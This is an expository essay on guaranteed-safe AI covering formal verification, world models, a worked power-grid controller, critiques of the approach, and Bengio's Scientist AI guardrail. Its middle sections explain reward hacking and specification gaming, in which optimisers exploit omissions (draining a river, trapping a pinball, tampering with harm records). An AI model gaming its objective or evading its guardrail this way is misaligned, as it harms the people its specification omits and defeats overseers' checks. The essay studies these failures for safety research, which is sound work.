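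AI can now do much of this labour, and general-purpose models have produced some of the most striking results. In May 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus settled nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and wrote its proofs in Lean, as Scott Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*. In June, an OpenAI employee used the company's Sol model to formalise a counterexample to another of Erdős's conjectures. *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) reports that this produced 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks, including hard theorems whose formalisation had "seemed like a fantasy" in 2025. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate hard optimisation problems. Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* describes the proof, which also has a Lean version.

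Software verification has become cheaper too. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified at roughly 1/20 to 1/40 of the previous cost. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports a much larger project, in which Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs average about 1.5 million lines per library, so people have to rely on a checker. The proofs apply to the compiled code that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

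For software, then, the effort of writing proofs is no longer a strong objection to verification. AI can also redo a proof when the requirements change, which matters for guarantees that people have to renew every day. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) expects AI agents to make verification practical for much more of the infrastructure behind AI, but warns that verification cannot remove every risk.

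The case is weaker for physical systems. A theorem or a program has an exact description, and most of the 2026 results involve no probabilities. Bounding the risk of a blackout under a neural controller requires a model of the grid, and the proof may have to cover an enormous number of cases that have little in common. Better AI can find shorter proofs where they exist, but some controllers may have no shorter proof, and an unsafe controller has no valid proof of safety.

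No algorithm can decide the safety of every program, but *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* points out that a particular program can still have a safety proof. The paper recommends designing systems with a proof in mind instead of trying to prove their safety afterwards. Safeguarded AI's original plan did this by training controllers to be easy to verify.

### The main designs on the three scales

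The table below combines the scales for world models, specifications and verifiers. Dalrymple's thesis gives the W and V levels for Safeguarded AI, and Dalrymple and colleagues give the W levels for Bengio's agenda and for Tegmark and Omohundro's. The other entries come from applying the level definitions to each design.

| Design | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot released after evaluations and red-teaming | W0 | S1 or S2 | V1 to V4 |
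| Bengio's estimates of the probability of harm | W2, or W4 with further checks | Depends on how people define harm | V6 or above, depending on what is known about convergence |
| Seshia and co-authors' verified AI, for a self-driving car | W3 | S3 | V9 |
| Davidad's Open Agency Architecture | W3 | S5 | V9 |
| Safeguarded AI, original design | W2 to W4 | S5 | V7 to V9 |
| Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe systems | W4 | S3 for simple devices | V9 |
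| The grid controller | W3 | S3 | V9, or V10 with the three-number certificate |

Most of these entries describe what a design would achieve if it worked. Only the chatbot is in everyday use.

The levels are ordinal, so the step from V8 to V9 need not be worth as much as the step from V1 to V2, and adding a design's three levels together would be meaningless. A high level on one scale does not make up for a low one on another. For example, a V9 proof in a W1 model gives a sound bound on what happens inside a black-box simulator, but the real grid may behave differently.

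## What the guarantee does and does not promise

For the grid controller, the verifier shows that the probability of a blackout within 24 hours is at most 0.455% if the grid starts in the Normal state, behaves only in ways the world model allows and stays under the verified policy. Each of these conditions can fail, and the result covers only events that meet the specification's definition of a blackout.

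| Condition | How it could fail on the grid |
|---|---|
| The world model allows everything that can really happen | A frozen gas pipeline stops every reserve station at once, which makes a blackout far likelier than the model allows |
| The specification covers every harm that matters | The controller prevents blackouts by running an old coal station next to a school all winter |
| The controller in use is the one the verifier checked | A technician installs an update after the check |
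| People use the controller within the stated conditions | The operators switch it on when the grid is already Strained, where the worst case is 2.4% |

Ordinary engineering can deal with some of these failures. Software can refuse to start the controller unless the grid is Normal, and a cryptographic signature can reveal whether anyone has changed the program since the check. Omissions from the model and the specification are much harder to rule out.

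*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes the same problem in software written by AI agents. It uses "model gap" for a mismatch between the model and the world, and "requirement gap" for a mismatch between the written requirements and what people want. A proof closes neither gap. For example, a proof that a database survives a crash may assume the disk saves data in a way the actual disk does not.

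Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can certify that either gap is closed. People often discover what they want only when they see a system do something else. For example, a company may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an AI agent has paid one. A gap can also open later, as when an update to a graphics driver leaves too little memory for a program that used to run correctly. The researchers recommend using evidence from deployment to keep revising the model and the requirements.

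### Adding the chance that the model is wrong

The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues, where ε limits the chance of a model error at each of n steps, applies to a policy that certainly meets the specification in the model. The grid controller has some risk even there. If we call that risk δ and assume the worst, that every model error leads to a blackout, the total risk is at most

δ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

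With δ at 0.455% and n at 24 hours, this gives the following bounds.

| ε per hour | Chance that the model fails within 24 hours | Bound on a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.455% |
| 0.00001 | 0.024% | 0.479% |
| 0.0001 | 0.240% | 0.694% |
| 0.001 | 2.37% | 2.83% |
| 0.01 | 21.4% | 21.9% |

When ε is 0.001, model error adds about five times the risk that the verifier calculated. Staying within the operators' 0.5% limit would require an ε below about 0.00002, or one error in about 53,000 hours.

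The engineers can reduce ε by making the model more cautious, which can tighten the real-world bound even though it loosens the bound in the model. For example, they might allow a Strained grid a 3% chance of blacking out each hour instead of 2%. This raises δ to 0.68%, but if it also lowers ε from 0.001 to 0.0001, the total falls from 2.83% to 0.92%.

### Where the error rate comes from

A proof cannot establish ε, because ε depends on how well the model fits the world. If the engineers estimated it from past records, then by the rule of three they would need about 159,000 hours without a model error to show, at 95% confidence, that ε is low enough to meet the operators' limit. That is about 18 years, during which the grid would change.

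A constant ε also describes omissions poorly. If the engineers forgot that all the reserve stations depend on one pipeline, the model was wrong from the first hour. It would make more sense to add a single probability that the model has a dangerous omission. If that probability is 1%, it adds at most 1 percentage point to the risk, and shortening the horizon would not necessarily reduce that amount.

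Automatic checks on a model's form give little indication of its accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models write formal models of nine small games, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 passed checks such as whether the probabilities summed to one. Only 28 of those exactly matched the structure of a reference model.

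The other 106 were not all wrong, since two good models can divide a situation into states differently. But on average, the generated models reproduced only 31% to 56% of the reference structure, depending on the language model. Djaffal and colleagues switched off the language models' step-by-step reasoning, so better results may be possible.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes estimating a model's error during use. The system compares predictions with observations and corrects its safety estimates when they differ. This could detect that a model is becoming outdated, but it cannot reveal an omission that has not yet affected any observation.

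### What the critics are attacking

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) defends the approach. It names Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* as the most substantive critiques she knew of. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, attended the workshop that led to the 2024 Guaranteed Safe AI paper but did not believe the paper's core claims.

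The two sides partly disagree about what is being promised. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that anyone who wants to be sure an AI never escapes or invents bioweapons should run only versions that provably do neither. Dickson understood advocates to be promising failure rates of effectively zero in the physical world. Agustín Martínez Suñé objected that the 2024 paper offers only an upper limit on the probability of failure, and Ammann also disclaims "100% safety".

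Dickson replied that the weaker promise is of little use against the threats that matter most. A DNA synthesis machine that produces a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is not safe enough. The arithmetic of model error supports this reply. If society tolerates a one-in-a-million chance of such a pathogen per year, the chance of a model error over the year must be smaller still, and no set of records could show that it is. A probabilistic guarantee is much more useful against a local blackout, where people might accept a 0.5% risk.

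### Proofs about symbols

Dickson's most basic objection is that mathematicians prove things about symbols, not about the world. Engineers formally verified part of the computer system that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could show that the design was free of certain errors for every permitted input, but not that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not make the computer fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed only about a fifth of the risk to software.

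Ammann accepts that the guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might predict only that a machine's temperature stays below 50 degrees. She also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The simulation represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. This shows that a simple model can be useful, but as Ammann notes, nobody has proved a limit on the simplification's error, so the robot doesn't show that a simple model can support a sound bound.

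Omohundro made a related point in the discussion of Dickson's post. Engineers design the world's roughly five million bridges with models that also leave out a great deal, yet most of those bridges stand for decades. This is good evidence against Dickson's further claim that guarantees about physical systems will at best concern rough approximations over short periods.

A guarantee may only need to cover a short period. Ammann describes a design called black-box simplex, which combines an advanced AI controller with a simpler backup controller. Before each step, the verifier checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety a couple of steps later. If not, the backup takes over immediately. The long-term guarantee then depends on the backup, which is easier to verify than the AI controller.

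Dickson's objection defeats any claim to have proved what will happen in the world. It leaves intact the conditional claim that the system will meet its specification if the world model is accurate. Engineers already rely on conditional claims of this kind when they open a bridge.

### Measuring the starting point

A prediction also needs a starting point, and Dickson argues that nobody can measure it well enough. A 2024 map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, and a model of a whole person would need far more.

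The objection is strong against exact predictions but much weaker when the proof only has to establish a bound. The proof for the water tank covered every starting level up to 100 litres, so nobody had to measure the level precisely. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a frictionless spring. The total energy E stays constant, so the weight can never move farther than √(2E/k) from its resting point, where k is the spring's stiffness. An upper limit on the starting energy is therefore enough to limit how far the weight will ever move.

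The argument is stronger where small differences grow quickly, as in the weather. Ammann concedes that the approach suits fields that scientists understand well and where chaotic behaviour does not dominate.

### Biology and people

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal included AI systems that would make a biochemical design only if it was provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson argues that checking whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body, with some 36 trillion cells, over several years.

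Ammann suggests a much smaller problem. To infect someone, a virus has to get into a cell. A verifier could compare every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair would let the virus in. If none would, the virus cannot infect people. She points out that the check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they enter cells too.

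This shows that answering a safety question can be far easier than making a full prediction. But the check would still require a complete list of the surface proteins and a reliable way to rule out each interaction, and Ammann admits that the larger defence system she builds on this idea is beyond current capabilities. The check also covers only infection, so a sequence that lets bacteria produce a poison could pass, although the specification in the 2024 paper is meant to exclude toxic chemicals too.

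Omohundro's even simpler proposal is that synthesis machines should make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. The proof would then cover only the machine's behavior, and the board would still have to judge the biology. This is more feasible, but it gives up the claim that a proof can show a design is safe for humans.

Ammann does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Electricity demand is easier to model because the choices of millions of households largely average out.

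In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of near-future AI in general when arguing that it is important. Ammann answers that many narrow guarantees could add up, especially if they protect infrastructure that a hostile AI system might attack. That is a reason to pursue the work, but it is a different benefit from a guarantee about the most capable AI systems themselves.

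### Does every safety method depend on assumptions?

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model just moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer researchers to analyse specific threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it at all.

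Testing, like a guarantee based on a world model, relies on an assumption. Testers expect the future to resemble their tests, and people can examine that assumption more easily once it is written down. But experience may still be a better guide than a model to common harms. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin was safe for most patients decades before anyone knew how it worked. They relied on one broad assumption, that future patients would resemble past ones, whereas a model of the human body would need thousands of detailed assumptions. For very rare harms, collecting enough experience takes too long.

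Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would have to predict the world reliably. But such a system would need only one plan that works, and its predictions could come from a network that nobody can understand. A verifier needs a model that people can audit and that covers everything the policy might cause.

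Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring a system during use but thinks it would be "entirely pointless" if we really had a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but when the guarantee is conditional, the monitor looks for signs that the conditions have failed. The objection still shows how much the word "guaranteed" can mislead people who never see the conditions.

### What certification means in other industries

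Certified industries also combine calculations with assumptions. American and European regulators ask that any failure that would destroy an airliner have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Testing this directly would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft, so manufacturers calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts. Regulators also forbid designs in which any single failure could be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability, which gives some protection when the calculation is wrong.

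Regulators require more thorough development and review for more critical programs. They do not ask for the probability that the software contains a design error, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate it. Estimating ε presents the same difficulty. Formal proofs can contribute to development and review, but they cover only part of that work. As a commenter on Dickson's post explains, a 2015 proof for ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu, assumed that aircraft respond correctly to the advice and have no mechanical faults. The researchers used simulations to investigate many of the problems they found.

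Certification has failed when such assumptions were wrong. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in an automatic system that pushed the nose down. In 2018 and 2019, two crews facing several alarms at once could not regain control, and 346 people died.

Nuclear engineers calculate how often a reactor core is likely to suffer damage, and American regulators use once in 10,000 years per reactor as a benchmark. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck a plant whose owners had planned for about 6 metres. It disabled nearly all the backup generators, and three cores melted. Even exact failure rates for the individual generators would not have revealed the risk that one flood could disable so many of them together.

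In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. But the bounds for drugs come mainly from trials on patients, and regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. Aviation regulators also investigate accidents, order repairs and ground aircraft. They can judge a new airliner against decades of experience with similar ones, and many of their rules exist because an earlier model left something out. The first AI controllers for power grids will have no comparable record.

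## Strong optimisation against an incomplete specification or model

An omission from an airliner's safety model usually does damage only if events happen to expose it. An omission is more dangerous when an AI planner searches millions of policies for the best one that passes the safety check, because the search can select a policy that exploits the omission.

Suppose an AI system proposes plans for running a power grid, and one candidate in a million is harmful but passes verification because the model or the specification leaves out the harm. The risk from a single random candidate is almost negligible. But if the system tries ten million candidates, an average of ten will be harmful plans that pass, and the chance that there are none is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 0.005%.

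Suppose 9,990 harmless candidates also pass. A system that picked at random from the 10,000 would choose a harmful plan once in 1,000 times. A system that picked the cheapest would choose a harmful plan far more often if those plans cost less, for example because they skip expensive maintenance that the specification should have required but didn't.

Stopping at the first plan that passes doesn't help if the specification is very hard to meet. If, out of ten billion candidates, only one harmless plan passes but 10,000 harmful ones do, the first plan to pass is very likely to be harmful.

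These figures treat the candidates as independent random draws. Similar plans tend to pass or fail together, so ten million variations on one safe plan might include no harmful ones. But a capable planner learns from earlier attempts. Once it finds a plan that exploits an omission, it tries similar ones, and the one-in-a-million rate no longer applies. In the two-room experiment by Tian and colleagues, longer search also made plans worse beyond a certain point.

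This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may therefore need to be highly accurate if the AI system is good at planning.

### A river that the specification leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose objective includes only some of the things people value. Resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to trade one thing for another. The paper proves that if the robot settles on a final state, everything the objective omits is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted thing a little further and use the freed resources to raise its score.

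For example, suppose a controller divides 100 units of river water a day between a town, some farms and the lower river, where people fish. The specification requires 40 units for the town, and the controller's objective is to deliver as much as possible to the farms. Suppose also that the combined value to farmers and fishermen is 2√x + 3√r, where x is the number of units the farms get and r is the number that stay in the river.

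| Water for the farms | Water left in the river | Value to people | Does the town get its 40 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 23.2 | Yes |
| 18 | 42 | 27.9 | Yes |
| 40 | 20 | 26.1 | Yes |
| 60 | 0 | 15.5 | Yes |

All four plans pass the check. The controller chooses the last one, which is worse for people than giving the farms nothing. A cautious trial that delivered 18 units would have looked like a success.

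The loss here is limited, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it can be arbitrarily large under two further conditions. Roughly, the first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and the second is that something the specification omits can fall low enough to outweigh the gains. The first condition tends to hold when each further increase in a good thing adds less value relative to the resources it requires.

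### When a score is safe to maximise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy for what people want as unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy while making things worse for people. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A score that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean.

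Even this second score fails if the robot can make random choices. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the kitchen for certain and the bedroom with 90% probability scores 0.9 but is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for finite models with ordinary reward functions. If the system can use any randomised policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as people would or ranks them all equally. If the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies always exist.

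The score a planner uses to choose among policies that pass a specification can be a proxy of this kind, though the pass-or-fail specification itself is not. Verified limits don't generally exempt such a score from the theorem, which applies to any set of policies that contains every policy close enough to one of its members. If a policy meets a probability limit with room to spare, all policies close enough to it also meet the limit, so the set of passing policies satisfies this condition.

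The theorem shows only that gaming is possible. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", because it also counts cases where the proxy undervalues something good that the system would never discover. For example, a proxy for washing dishes could count as hackable because it undervalues solving climate change, which a dishwashing robot is unlikely to do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a looser definition from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), under which a reasonable proxy is hackable only if maximising it leaves people worse off than some reference policy would. For a grid, the reference could be the human operators' policy.

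In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained policies in many small simulated worlds, using distorted versions of a known true reward as proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, further optimisation of the proxy eventually lowered the true reward. At first, a policy can move directly towards a higher proxy reward, which also raises the true reward if the two are similar enough. Once it reaches the boundary of what is achievable, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along that boundary, which may lower the true reward.

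They also derived a rule for stopping training in time. They measure the difference between the two rewards as an angle, which is zero if both rank all policies alike. If the angle is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. If θ is 30 degrees, the threshold is half the maximum rate.

The rule prevented every such drop in the experiments, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the real angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Engineers therefore need a reliable limit on how wrong their proxy is, which is hard to get if they don't know what it leaves out.

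### Enough water, and a minimum for the river

Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that can be fully satisfied. Such a specification would remove the reason to drain the river but wouldn't forbid it. If the water company asked for at least 18 units of water for the farms, instead of as much as possible, a controller that also minimised pumping would stop at 18. But if running the pumps at full power were cheaper than adjusting them, a controller that minimised costs might drain the river anyway.

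A minimum for the river would give more protection. If at least 20 units must stay in it, a controller that maximises farm water reaches a value of 26.1, up from 23.2 at the start. Davidad's broader minimum, under which everyone has the resources to keep their previous standard of living, could prevent harms that nobody listed. For example, it could rule out drying up the river, because that would reduce the fishermen's incomes. But the world model would have to include the link between the river and those incomes, and the controller could still sacrifice anything that does not affect living standards.

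Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that keeps everything its score omits exactly as it was. With a suitable score, any increase in the score then benefits people. They acknowledge that it is hard to require this of a robot when the omitted things are many and unknown.

### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a milder optimiser called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human might take, and picks at random from the top few per cent. If an action a has probability D(a) in that distribution, a quantilizer that uses the top fraction q picks a with probability at most D(a)/q. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the ordinary actions.

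If one in a million of the grid operators' own plans has a hidden harm, a quantilizer that picks from their top 1% will choose a harmful plan at most one time in 10,000. If it picks from the top millionth, the bound rises to 100% and gives no protection.

A similar bound applies to verification. If 1% of the operators' plans pass the check, a plan picked at random from those that pass is at most 100 times as likely to be harmful as one picked from all their plans. If only one in ten billion passes, the bound is useless. This defence therefore suits tasks people can already do fairly well, but not tasks that need plans no human would propose.

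The bound also weakens when the system makes many choices in a row. If it picks each hour's action from the top 10%, a sequence of 24 actions can be 10²⁴ times as likely as it would be if the operators were choosing. Picking a whole day's plan at once keeps the factor at 10, but the bound could still fail to limit a harm that builds up over many days. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

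According to *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), quantilization gives the best worst-case result if the operators' average hidden harm is limited and hidden benefits have an upper limit. Without that upper limit, rare but enormous benefits could mask serious harms in the average, and copying the operators is the only approach with a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with flawed scores. In pinball, a system trained to maximise its score trapped the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers did better than full optimisation in all three games, but clearly better than imitating human players in only one. In pinball, the only game where a theoretical guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

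### Short periods and repeated review

If the controller could change the farms' share by only 5 units a week, people might notice the falling river and revise the objective in time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated revision can guarantee improvement under several conditions. People must know what matters most to them at each review. The robot must not change the world too quickly between reviews, and it must waste nothing, so that whatever it takes from one thing goes to another. They add that the robot must not interfere with people's ability to change its objective.

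Karwowski and colleagues found that Goodhart effects were less severe in agents that gave little weight to the future, which is some evidence for short horizons. But a weekly review may miss slow damage, such as fish stocks that collapse two years after the river falls. A plan that exploits an omission in the specification will also keep passing repeated checks until someone finds the omission and corrects it.

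### How wide should the set of models be?

The Open Agency Architecture relied on credal sets for much of its protection, because a plan is rejected if any model in the set includes the hidden harm, however unlikely that model seems. Mixing models adds no protection if they all omit the harm. Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that the set must be large enough to come close to reality, and that the method does not deal with facts nobody has thought of.

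A set of models wide enough to expose hidden harms may also lead engineers to reject every useful plan. Suppose they assume that each untested action has between zero and w probability of causing a disaster, and the operators accept plans with a total risk of up to 0.5%. One untested action is in fact very dangerous, but nobody knows which. The engineers can be sure of rejecting it only if w is above 0.5%, and then they reject every plan that includes an untested action. If w is 0.01%, a plan with 50 untested actions can pass, even though one of them may be the dangerous one.

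To escape the dilemma, the engineers would need a set that is wide for the dangerous action and narrow for the others. Choosing such a set requires evidence about how the actions differ. Worst-case reasoning can use that evidence, but the engineers have to get it some other way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in an extreme version of the problem, where people assume nothing about how the robot will raise its score, the best worst-case choice is to switch it off immediately.

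Readers of Kolly and Segerie's post discussed the same problem for computer security. One asked whether the world model would have to include every zero-day, a software flaw that its makers don't know about. Another suggested rejecting any action unless the model can rule out, with high confidence, that the action exploits such a flaw. This reader expected the AI system to then learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify. The first reader doubted that a system restricted this way could do useful work competitively.

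A small demonstration could show whether the dilemma has a solution. It would need a simple world where a useful plan passes and a plan with a hidden harm fails, even though the engineers did not write that harm into the models. When a reader suggested early on that such a minimal example should exist, davidad agreed.

Kolly and Segerie's roadmap scheduled a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" for the third quarter of 2023. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making that uses credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions. A commenter who had studied the theory for half a year could not work out what "infra-Bayesian Super Mario" meant, and reported that Vanessa Kosoy, one of the theory's developers, could not either.

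About two years after the post, one of its authors wrote in a review that the demonstration had not appeared, and called the lack of prototypes the main reason for not recommending more "safe by design" research agendas to policymakers. Another commenter had also wanted minimal prototypes early, but expected them to fail. In a later funding call, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency invited self-contained prototypes in settings such as Atari games.

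## Language-model assistants and general agents

People use language models as assistants, which answer questions, and as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, databases and payment systems. Safety is harder to guarantee for both than for a grid controller, which has one job and a short list of possible actions.

An assistant's advice affects the world through the people who read it, so isolating the system does not make it safe. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes letting the system choose only from a limited set of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. That could work for a yes-or-no forecast, but it would rule out most of what people want from an assistant.

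It is also unclear what the specification should forbid. Whether advice harms someone depends on their circumstances and on the definition of harm. One user may ask about leaving a secure job to start a business, another about a medicine or a faulty boiler, so nobody can list the relevant variables in advance.

Engineers can seek a weaker guarantee. They could require only that the assistant never gives advice it believes to be harmful, or they could leave advice out of the guarantee and restrict only what the system does with a defined set of tools.

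### Specifications about beliefs

A specification could forbid an assistant from giving advice that it believes has more than a 1% chance of harming the user. Engineers then don't have to write a model of medicine, because the specification relies on what the assistant has learned. But this specification doesn't protect users from the assistant's mistakes. If two drugs are dangerous together in 20% of patients and the assistant puts the risk at 0.1%, the specification allows it to recommend them. A rule against lying prevents deception but has the same gap, since an assistant can, without lying, repeat a false claim that it sincerely believes.

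Engineers also need a reliable way to extract the information the system holds internally, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. Language models are trained to imitate human text and then to give answers that people approve of. If we ask such a model for the risk of a drug, it may give the figure a person would give or would like to hear, even if its internal calculations contain a more accurate one.

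### A predictor that does not act

Yoshua Bengio wants to get honest probabilities from a separate AI system that has no goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call this system Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of it generates theories that explain the data, and another part uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

Scientist AI could help researchers directly or serve as a guardrail for an untrusted agent. Before the agent acts, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the proposed action would cause harm, and ordinary software blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. In this design, Scientist AI's theories are the world model, the description of harm and the threshold form the specification, and the verifier compares the estimate with the threshold.

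LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is developing the system. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, explains that its training data would record that a certain website published the sentence "the Earth is flat", whereas a chatbot's would contain only the sentence itself. The predictor would treat whether the Earth is flat as an unknown and infer it from all the evidence. If flat-Earth claims flooded the internet, the predictor would learn more about the people who make them, but would not necessarily assign a higher probability to the Earth being flat.

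The data would use a distinct form for established facts, such as measurements and proofs, and users would ask questions in that form. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that this reveals what the AI believes instead of what a human would say, and that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. A later paper from LawZero more cautiously describes the problem of latent knowledge as only partly solved, because a neural network could hold beliefs it cannot express in language.

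### Choosing a cautious theory

Several theories may fit the data but disagree about whether an action is dangerous. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares these theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If all members are equally credible, the only safe course is to rely on the one who predicts the most harm. If some are less credible, we can give their predictions less weight.

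For example, an agent proposes to delete a company's old customer files. Three theories about the backup system remain after the predictor has processed the data.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm under the theory | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the backup is complete | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B: the backup may have gaps | 9% | 20% | 1.8% |
| C: the backup has failed | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

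The average chance of harm is the sum of the products, about 2.8%. A guardrail that compared this average with a 5% threshold would allow the deletion. But if theory B is true, the real risk is 20%.

The first bound in the paper applies when observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of probability and chance of harm, which is B, and uses B's chance of harm. With enough data, this is never lower than the chance of harm under the true theory, because the true theory eventually becomes the most probable. The chosen theory is no more probable than the true one but has at least as high a product, so its chance of harm must be at least as high.

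The result requires the true theory to be among the candidates from the start, with a probability above zero. It also doesn't specify how much data is enough. An agent's observations are rarely independent, since what it sees next depends on what it has done.

With dependent data, the true theory may never become the most probable, so Bengio and colleagues use a weaker result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its starting value. The proof resembles the one for barrier certificates. The reciprocal of the true theory's probability never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ.

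This gives two bounds, each of which holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. In the first, the true chance of harm is at most

(highest product) ÷ (δ × starting probability of the true theory).

If the true theory started at 10% and δ is 5%, the bound for the deletion is 1.8% ÷ 0.5%, or 360%, which is useless.

The second bound uses a set of plausible theories. To build the set, the guardrail ranks all theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, there is again a probability of at least 1 − δ that the set always contains the true theory. When it does, the true chance of harm is no higher than the highest chance of harm under any theory in the set.

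With α at 5%, the set contains A and B, and the highest chance of harm is 20%. But in this example the guarantee requires α to be below 0.5%, which adds C to the set and raises the bound to 90%. Nobody knows the true theory's starting probability, so the engineers would have to assume a lower limit for it.

The set also helps when two theories fit the data equally well. One may predict when harm occurs and the other when somebody records it, and more data cannot distinguish them as long as the records are accurate. A small enough α keeps both theories in the set with high probability. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

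### The exploding bandit

The same paper tested these guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever had ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features added to the reward. There were 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. A reward above a certain level made the machine explode and ended the game, which otherwise lasted up to 25 pulls. The agent preferred levers with high expected rewards, so pursuing its goal made an explosion more likely.

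The researchers ran 10,000 games with each kind of guardrail and varied the threshold. One guardrail, included for comparison, knew the hidden list. With a low threshold it prevented nearly all explosions, but with a threshold of 10% explosions were common. This is expected, because 25 pulls with a 10% risk each lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

A guardrail that averaged over all theories prevented every explosion at low thresholds but allowed many at higher ones. The performance of the guardrail based on the plausible set depended heavily on α. Explosions were frequent when α was near 1, and when α was near 0 the guardrail blocked almost every lever and earned little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the simple average.

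For the guarantee to hold with 95% probability in this game, α must be below 0.05 ÷ 1,024, or about one in 20,000. At values that low, the guardrail is likely to block nearly everything. The useful settings lacked this guarantee, and at high values of α the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of levers that exploded half the time.

### What a neural network loses

These bounds assume exact probabilities. A computer could calculate them for 1,024 theories, but not for every theory about the world that an assistant might need, so Bengio would train a neural network to estimate them. If engineers knew the network was never off by more than 0.2 percentage points, they could lower a 1% threshold to 0.8% and keep the guarantee.

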